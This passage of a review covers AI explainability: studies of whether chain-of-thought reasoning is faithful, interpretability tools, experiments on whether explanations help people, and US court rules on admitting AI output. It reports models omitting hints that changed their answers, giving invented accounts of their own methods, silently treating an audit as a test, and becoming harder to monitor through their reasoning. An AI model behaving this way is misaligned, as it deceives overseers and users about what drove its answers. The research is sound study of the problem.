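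Many current models also write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The software first draws the working r from P(r | x), then the answer a from P(a | x, r). Because the working is part of the input for the answer, it can affect the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the network also does calculations between words that need not appear in the text.

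### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot look up what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasons. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues to questions from a reasoning benchmark, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

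Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tried six kinds of hint on two models that write long chains of thought. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is no safer to rely on than a brief one. Where reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, increased the models' use of hints, the reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

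Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with a hint towards a wrong answer, picked at random. A case counted only if the answer changed to the one in the hint. The measure is then

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning openly relied on the hint ÷ all changed answers

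Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Each row of the table covers 5,976 attempts.

| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Reasoning openly relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
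| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Some answers would have changed by chance. A sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to first place, changed 186 answers, so chance probably explains few of the changes overall. Chance could explain a larger share of the 650 changes in the first row.

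The average across all models was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was almost no help in predicting its score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were blunter, that his judge used a broader definition and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Because two versions of one test gave such different results, none of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the chance that a given explanation is faithful. Both tests do show that a model's reasoning often leaves out something that decided the answer.

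The measured rate at which the model mentioned the professor hint depends heavily on what counts as a mention. The rate was 53.9% under the stricter measure and 97.3% when any reference to the expert counted. In many cases the model apparently noted the professor's opinion, then presented its answer as if it had worked it out independently. Someone who checked only whether the hint appeared in the text would have missed its effect on the answer.

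The recipient of an answer may never see the model's chain of thought. In a rougher count by keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the evidence doesn't go that far, because a final answer to a multiple-choice question needs little discussion. Still, a client who receives only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

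The problem also occurs without the artificial cues used in these experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictory answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time, the arguments cannot both be the reason for its answers. Models that write long chains of thought did better on these tests but still failed some.

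*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to the whole method, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and an account of a calculation can be incomplete without being false. This is a good reason not to call all such reasoning fabricated, but it is less help to someone who has to rely on the answer, because in these experiments the omitted hint is what changed the answer.

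### Asking the model directly

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether asking a model a follow-up question reveals why it gave an answer. They inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. In one task, the model had to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The inserted sentence ruled out Einstein, either for an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientists had co-opted his name). The researchers then asked the model why Einstein was not on the list.

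They used 50 tasks of this kind. Without a planted sentence, the expected item appeared more than 99% of the time.

| Model | Expected item still listed (extreme / plausible reason) | Follow-up reply gave the planted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Most replies gave some other respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a variety of scientific fields. The rates on the right are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the follow-up question even when the planted sentence had failed to keep Einstein off the list. If so, DeepSeek-R1's 35% could be as high as 63% when only the lists that changed are counted. The correction hardly affects the rates for the extreme reasons, where the replies were least accurate.

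Asking a model whether it noticed a specific cue may work better than asking why it gave an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) covers more than 9,000 cases across 11 models and found that the models almost never mentioned a hint unprompted but confirmed noticing it when asked directly. A cross-examiner who already suspects the right cue could use this approach. But the confirmation is also generated text, and it means little unless the model answers "no" to the same question when there was no hint.

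Someone who suspects that a cue influenced the answer can instead repeat the hint experiment on that case, by deleting the cue, running the question several times and seeing whether the answer changes. This tests the cue's effect without relying on the model's own explanation. Like the counterfactuals for the loan applicant, it covers only the changes somebody thinks to try.

### What written reasoning is still good for

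The Einstein experiment is also evidence that chains of thought can affect answers, since one sentence in the working changed most of the lists. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It examines 16 models step by step and calls a step necessary if the answer depends on it. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on questions about sentiment and school mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception, since 74% to 88% of its steps were necessary on five of six tasks, though only 24% were on medical questions.

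The two results are compatible, because a model can follow an instruction that someone inserts into its written reasoning and still not need most of the steps it normally writes. An unnecessary step can still be true, since a network that can classify a short review directly will give the same answer with or without an argument. But readers cannot assume that the model reached its answer through the steps it wrote.

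A model's chain of thought can be worth reading even when it is incomplete. OpenAI researchers report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that watching the chain of thought works better in practical settings than watching the model's actions alone. A mention of an improper influence is a good reason to investigate, but finding no mention is weak evidence that there was no such influence.

Chains of thought seem to be getting worse as a source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies the likely causes. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out any working, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over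 what it writes. Neither ability is a direct measure of monitorability, but the researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

### The addition of 36 and 59

Researchers can check whether a model's stated method is the one it used by comparing it with what happens inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", units that often respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

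For 36 + 59, the trace showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This was a false account of how the model got the answer, but it justifies the answer well because anyone can follow the steps and check the result. Such a false account is harmless in arithmetic, but it matters more when the answer is a judgement that the stated steps can't settle on their own, such as whether a witness is credible.

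In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model's written working for a problem involving the square root of 0.64 matched the intermediate steps inside the network. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the written working described a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. The missing trace suggests that the calculation didn't happen but doesn't prove it, because the researchers' tools capture only part of what the network does.

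A medical example was more encouraging. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. The model proposed visual disturbances and gave pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. Its internal features for pre-eclampsia were active before the word had appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed those features, the most likely answer changed to a symptom of a different illness. The stated reason seems to have matched the internal one in this case, though the symptoms were typical of pre-eclampsia.

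### How far researchers can read a model's internals

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas a case file or an intelligence report runs to thousands of words.

Newer tools aim to translate a model's internal activity directly into words, without the tracing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the second reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and reconstructed numbers, on the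 theory that a description must contain real information if the numbers can be rebuilt from it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, even though the model's text didn't mention one. The researchers confirmed their audit findings by independent methods.

That confirmation is essential because training rewards recovering the numbers and does not directly reward a true description. A fluent translation can therefore raise the same doubt as a fluent self-explanation, though researchers can at least check the translation against the model's internal activity.

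Other tools read out single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* an improved Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Cammarata, who is more optimistic than most of the field has been, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons directly, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. Knowing what most neurons respond to would be a large advance, but someone would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one answer.

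Two leading laboratories have adopted less ambitious goals for interpretability research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Lindsey adds that the work is urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

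All of these methods need access to the model's internal numbers, so for a closed commercial model, only the developer and people it gives access to can use them. An outsider with a single disputed answer, such as the damages calculation that an expert witness ran through Microsoft's Copilot in the New York case *Matter of Weber*, has only the text to examine.

### What a cited source can settle

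Many language models can attach sources to their answers, and checking them is often the best use of a reader's time. If a cited document exists and supports the claim, the reader has a justification that doesn't depend on the model. Intelligence analysts, who must account for their sources anyway, can then cite the document itself. If the source is missing or is about something else, the claim has lost its support, however good the reasoning around it looks.

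Checking a model's claim does not reveal why the model made it. Lindsey and colleagues came across an example while studying addition. In a passage of academic text, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model reached 1995 partly by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, using some of the same features it used for 36 + 59. When the researchers swapped one of these features for another, the model's answer changed to 1998. A reader who looked up the article would find that 1995 was right, but could not tell from this that the model had used arithmetic.

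This makes no difference for a date, but it can matter a great deal for a conclusion that rests on many sources, because the model also affects which sources the reader sees. Suppose a lawyer's question reveals which answer she hopes for, and the model returns six real cases that support it and none of the four that go against it. The conclusion would be one-sided even though every citation passes the check. To discover this, she would have to search for the missing cases herself or ask again without revealing her view.

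## Do explanations help people judge a model's output?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it. A useful explanation leads people to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers test this with tasks that have known answers. They show people a model's output for each case, give only some of them an explanation, and compare how many mistakes people make with and without it.

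These two effects can cancel out, so they need separate measurements. If the model is right in a share a of cases, then

people's accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

where r is people's accuracy on the cases the model gets right and c is their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a is 84%, r is 94% and c is 60%. People then get 88.6% of cases right. An explanation that merely makes the model more persuasive might raise r to 96% and lower c to 50%, and people would still get 88.6% right. The total hides the fact that they now miss half of the model's mistakes instead of two-fifths.

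Asking people whether they trust the model, or like its explanations, measures neither r nor c. Someone who accepts every output may report complete trust but will never correct a mistake. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of two kinds of explanation for spotting fake reviews, prose from a language model and highlighted words, and found that they preferred the prose on all six qualities in the survey. For satisfaction, the average preference was 1.27 times the standard deviation of the ratings, which is a very large effect. But people could prefer the prose without spotting any more fake reviews.

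### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested an interpretable model of roughly the kind Rudin recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers in the United States estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. The model calculated each price as a weighted sum of either two facts about the flat (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Both versions of the model predicted the same price for almost every flat, so differences in behaviour came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

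In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. They also said they were more confident in it than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed it no more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

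The researchers had also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. Anyone looking at the weights could have spotted this, yet people who saw them corrected the price less than people who did not. The test statistics imply a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a repeat with 750 new people and lower prices.

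### Explanations compared with a confidence figure

Several earlier experiments found that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in those experiments were much better at the task than the people were. In one test of detecting deceptive reviews, people scored 51.1% alone, the model scored 87.0%, and people with the model's help scored 74.6%. Anything that persuaded people to defer to the model more would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

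Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model and the average person did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, with around 100 people in each condition. In one task people decided whether beer reviews were positive, and in another they did the same for book reviews. The model classified 84% of the 50 reviews in each task correctly. The third task used 20 questions from a law school admission test, on which the model scored 65%. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the test question.

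On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the model's recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. The one-point drop was not statistically significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. The totals again combined opposite effects. When the model was wrong, explaining only the recommended answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions but about 5% more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the model's mistakes there for themselves.

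The workers' opinions were more favourable than their scores. On beer reviews, 70% of the workers who saw the best-liked explanations, which a researcher had prepared by hand, called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure.

An explanation could add little to that confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted it to match how often the model was really wrong, and in each set of 50 reviews, seven of the model's eight mistakes were among the 25 outputs with the lowest confidence. A developer can produce such a figure only by validating the model on cases like the ones people will use it for.

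### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether people received an explanation made no significant difference.

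Who was better at the task mattered far more. Where people alone did better than the model, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the model did better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One pair of tasks, with the same experimental design and a model of the same accuracy, shows the contrast:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
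| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the model. If so, a judge or juror with no training in ballistics or DNA, who is most likely to need an explanation, is poorly equipped to use one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to carry out a similar analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

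That is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it is fairly weak. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, and an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow a stronger model would produce the same kind of gain.

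### Fraud analysts

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no professional experience to draw on. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a setting closer to real work. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using a model's risk score. Some cases came with no explanation, and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing inputs. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

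No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds ratios (the odds of a correct decision with an explanation divided by the odds without one) ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. These estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for the best-performing version runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

The effect on confidence was clearer, with three versions raising the odds of a more confident answer by roughly half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That may overstate the risk, because people can feel surer of the same decisions without accepting more wrong outputs. Still, an analyst who is more confident but no more accurate is less likely to ask a colleague to check the work.

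Professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants. Four of the five datasets were public and covered subjects such as credit, income and maternal health, so experience with fraud may not have helped much. Decisions were much less accurate where the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). Some of those cases were probably hard for everyone, but the result also fits with people relying on the model when it was wrong.

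### Why people accept wrong outputs

One proposed reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychology research in which listeners agreed with human explanations even when these were wrong. In their own law questions, even wrong recommendations came with a plausible argument, because the researchers had written one for every option. A reader who can't find the flaw in such an argument may well count it as evidence for the answer.

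Confident wording may work in a similar way. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment in English, French, German and Japanese. People saw hard trivia questions with the beginning of a model's response, and the researchers recorded whether they would rely on it. The researchers then calculated the risk of overreliance by multiplying the chance that people rely on a confidently worded answer by the chance that such an answer is wrong. For GPT-4o, this risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which seems reasonable for questions they could not answer themselves.

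Checking a model's recommendation also takes effort and rarely improves the result. Bansal and colleagues paid workers 5 cents for each correct review, and a review took about 17 seconds. Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 84% of the time, so even perfect checking could earn only another 0.8 cents per review on average (16% of 5 cents). They added bonuses for scores above 90% and 95% to make checking worthwhile. Outside the laboratory, an analyst with a long queue of cases faces the same trade-off between effort and benefit, usually without a bonus.

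An explanation makes a model's output easier to check only if it points to something the reader can verify quickly, and most attributions do not. A bar chart may show that the size of a payment raised its fraud score, but the analyst still has to find out whether the customer made the payment.

Information overload may be another cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so many numbers to look at that they overlooked how odd the three-bathroom flat was. The study's design may also have contributed, because people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who understood the model best had therefore just written down a figure that was too high, and may have kept their own price close to it.

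### Designs that reduced over-reliance

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 1,000 people to price all twelve flats before telling them that there was a model. People then saw its predictions next to their own and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured the model's influence as

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

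which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its figure. Seeing the weights of the two-fact model made no significant difference to this measure. More importantly, people who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat.

This supports making people decide first, but not conclusively. The researchers did not randomly assign people to decide before or after seeing the model. The new design also dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, and that change alone might have removed the problem.

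The fourth experiment, with 800 people, gives firmer evidence for a different remedy. A randomly chosen half saw a red warning whenever a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more than the others did, and those among them who saw the model's weights no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't. But the researchers knew which flats were unusual because they had invented them. In practice someone would have to build a detector for unusual cases, and it would miss some.

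Bansal and colleagues tested an adaptive explanation that also presented the case for the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was below its median. People became less likely to agree with the uncertain recommendations. But doubting the model helps only if people can then find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Giving people the underlying evidence may help them judge a model's output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked factual claims with an AI system's advice. Depending on the condition, they saw an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or only a number for the uncertainty, and everyone could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the advice was correct. Those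 who said they relied heavily on the system tended to use its explanations, while the others were more likely to use the documents. These results fit the idea that people want something they can check, but they do not prove that the documents made anyone sceptical, since sceptical people may open more documents.

Another option is to divide the work between people and the model instead of asking people to review the model's whole decision. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two. This comparison is exploratory, so the same caution applies as for explanations.

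### Jurors, lawyers and judges

*Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) analysed the responses of 569 online mock jurors to written testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and the defendant's gun. A firearms examiner had made this comparison by eye, and in some versions had also used a machine-learning program that gave a match score between 0 and 1. In those versions, a person involved in developing the program explained how it worked and what its limits were.

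The program made no detectable difference to how reliable, credible or scientific the jurors found the evidence. But 89% of them rated the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories for reliability, which left almost no room for a difference to show. The jurors said they understood the program less well than the examiner's method, though few said they had failed to follow the program.

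The study's design limits what we can learn from it about explanations. The program always came with the developer's testimony, so nobody saw an unexplained score. The program also always agreed with the examiner, so the jurors never had a machine error to catch.

*The Message or the Messenger* reports mock-jury studies with human experts instead of machines. In one study, the expert's testimony supported a guilty verdict, and each extra point of satisfaction with the expert's explanation multiplied the odds of that verdict by 1.88. For a juror with a 50% chance of voting guilty, one extra point would raise that chance to 65%. Whether the expert had a doctorate made no significant difference. Jurors may have reported more satisfaction because they already believed the expert, so the explanation may not have caused the whole effect. If jurors treat machine evidence similarly, a satisfying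 but unfaithful explanation could seriously mislead them.

Jurors may not defer more to a recommendation merely because it comes from a machine. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalyses experiments in which mock jurors received conflicting sentencing recommendations from a judge and an AI system. Whether the judge or the AI system made a given recommendation had no significant effect on the sentence. In the flat-price experiments, people likewise followed a black-box model about as closely when the researchers labelled it a human expert, but neither comparison tested the effect of an explanation.

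Lawyers have a more basic complaint about the usual methods. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes earlier research, some of it his own, in which lawyers saw passages with marks on the fragments that had most influenced a classifier. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to do with the marks. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. These reactions don't show whether lawyers would make better decisions with explanations in a more familiar form.

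Judges have also had trouble with counterfactuals. Eight sitting US state judges thought aloud while using a pretrial risk tool that showed how its recommendation would change if facts about the defendant were different. At first they mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones, and the counterfactuals did not change their decisions. Eight judges are too few to estimate how common this misunderstanding is, but it is a serious problem for a method whose main appeal is that anyone can understand it.

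Judges may not be over-relying on such tools. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the effect of AI aids on pretrial and sentencing decisions "modest or nonexistent". If judges mostly ignore a tool, the laboratory remedies for over-reliance won't help them, and a better explanation would need to show them when to give the tool more weight.

### From the laboratory to a trial or an assessment

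Bansal and colleagues told workers after every review whether they had answered correctly, so the workers could learn when the model fails. A juror usually decides one case and may never find out whether the verdict was right. An intelligence analyst may wait years to find out whether a judgment was right, or never find out. People could therefore be worse at catching a model's mistakes in real work than they were in these experiments.

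A trial also has safeguards that the experiments lack, since the other side can call its own expert and jurors deliberate together. Rogers and Vanderplas note that their jurors went through neither jury selection nor group deliberation, and saw none of the other evidence a real trial would include. One sceptical juror might notice something like the third bathroom and tell the other eleven. But a party to a case, unlike the researchers, cares which output people accept.

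The remedies also don't work equally well in every setting. An analyst can write down an estimate before seeing the model's output, but a juror can't compare two bullets unaided, so asking jurors to decide first would achieve little. It would make more sense for the forensic examiner to record a conclusion before seeing the program's score. The jury would then know whether the two had agreed independently.

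## When will a court admit the output of a model that nobody can fully explain?

No US federal rule of evidence expressly requires a model's output to come with an explanation. The test for admitting an output depends largely on who presents it. When an expert witness relies on a model, the judge has to check that the expert's method is reliable. When a police officer or technician simply reports what the software produced, the output may only have to pass a much weaker test.

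### The test for experts and the test for machines

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must persuade the judge that four things are more likely true than not:

- the testimony will help the jury;
- it is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- it reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

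Rulemakers added "more likely than not" to the text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges five factors for deciding whether a scientific method is reliable: whether it can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field generally accepts it. The list is flexible, and a method can pass without satisfying every factor. Some state courts, including New York's, use the older Frye test, which is based only on general acceptance.

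An opaque model can do well on all five factors. Researchers can test a face-matching network on photographs of known people, publish the results and calculate an error rate. A police laboratory can set a minimum image quality. They can do all this without knowing why the network matched two particular faces. It is harder to meet Rule 702's requirement that the expert apply the method reliably to the facts of the case. An expert who cannot tell what the network responded to in the disputed photograph has to argue from its results on similar photographs.

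Judge Richard Sullivan, a member of Furman's committee, was more pessimistic in November 2024. According to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, he thought the technology was reaching a point where no witness could explain how the machine learns. He thought such evidence might still be reliable but could not go through "the traditional Daubert analysis". That seems too strong, because most of the Daubert factors concern testing and acceptance, which a witness can discuss without explaining how the model produced any particular output.

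The weaker test is Rule 901(b)(9), which concerns authentication, or showing that an item is what the party offering it claims. For the result of a process or system, the party needs evidence that the process "produces an accurate result", but the judge only has to decide whether a reasonable jury could find the process accurate. If a judge thinks there is a one in three chance that a program is accurate, but accepts that reasonable jurors could believe the technician who vouches for it, the output would pass Rule 901(b)(9) but fail Rule 702.

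A court can accept very little evidence that a device is reliable. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose post was going missing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and followed it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that she could not testify about how the device worked, but she had done a test run by posting mail to her brother, and a federal appeals court accepted her testimony as sufficient proof of reliability. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules as its Reporter, comments in the committee's papers that such evidence is enough only under the low standard of Rule 901(b)(9).

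That standard seems tolerable for an AirTag, since most people know roughly what the device does and a single test of it is informative. It is less tolerable for software that draws conclusions. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the committee the example of Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if investigators feed the copy into an AI tool to infer who is connected to whom, the result is an opinion. The law professor Andrea Roth told the same meeting that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny. A party can sometimes supply a written certificate instead of a witness.

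Judges can still be strict under the weaker test. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had taken from the encrypted service SkyECC. Defence experts thought software had altered the data several times and that AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets. The prosecutors had only a certificate that someone had copied the files from a storage medium, and said they had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the messages. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of accuracy. Capra welcomes the outcome but thinks it risky to rely on authentication rules, which are "not even about reliability". He thinks the judge may have made a legal error, because no rule of evidence requires all evidence to be reliable.

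Law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines this proposal using federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026.

### Experts who could not explain their software

When an expert does testify, judges have had less trouble with opaque software. The lawyers Dyer, Karim and Park describe two exclusions in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (2025), an article reprinted in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

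In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a Delaware patent case, the court excluded testimony by the defendant's expert, who had used two commercial tools to help calculate damages on eight patents. He could not explain how one tool, Derwent, had arrived at the "Combined Patent Impact" score it gave each patent, which made his use of the score unreliable. He did understand how IPLytics, a tool labeled AI-powered, calculated a patent's competitive impact, but he had given its input factors equal values without any reason to think they reflected what a patent is worth. The court found one of the factors, the number of inventors, a "dubious" indicator of value.

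The expert's inability to explain the score therefore decided the Derwent ruling. It did not matter for IPLytics, because he could explain that score but could not justify using it. The Derwent ruling does not depend on machine learning, since an expert who borrows a simple formula from a vendor without learning what is in it has the same problem.

*Matter of Weber* (2024) concerned the management of a trust. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his damages calculation, but he could not remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge gave Copilot the same prompt repeatedly and got a different figure each time, a known hazard of software that picks its words partly by chance. When asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, Copilot replied that experts should verify them. That reply is no more trustworthy than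 other accounts language models give of themselves, but the changing figures are a defect in a calculation.

The court in Weber found the record "devoid of any evidence" that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this task, and did not trust the expert's damages figures. It held his ignorance of how Copilot worked against him, along with the missing prompt and the lack of any testing. Even if he had explained language models well, the court still would not have known what he had asked Copilot.

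In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025), by contrast, a federal court in New York let the plaintiff's expert testify even though he had consulted ChatGPT. He had asked it how best to attach the head of the maul in dispute, a heavy wood-splitting hammer, to its handle. He had already written his report, drawing on decades of experience, and wanted to confirm his findings. Nobody had to explain ChatGPT's answer because his opinion did not depend on it.

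A cross-check is harmless only if the expert already has sound work to check. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of a report by an expert for the manufacturer 3M. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the expert asked ChatGPT in one prompt to show how 3M was "0% at fault". Even a perfect explanation of how ChatGPT computed its answer would be little use to a jury that had not seen that prompt.

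Capra concludes from Weber and Jackson that judges are applying Rule 702 to AI well enough, and that a party offering AI output without an expert should have to give the same proof of reliability.

### Proposed Rule 707

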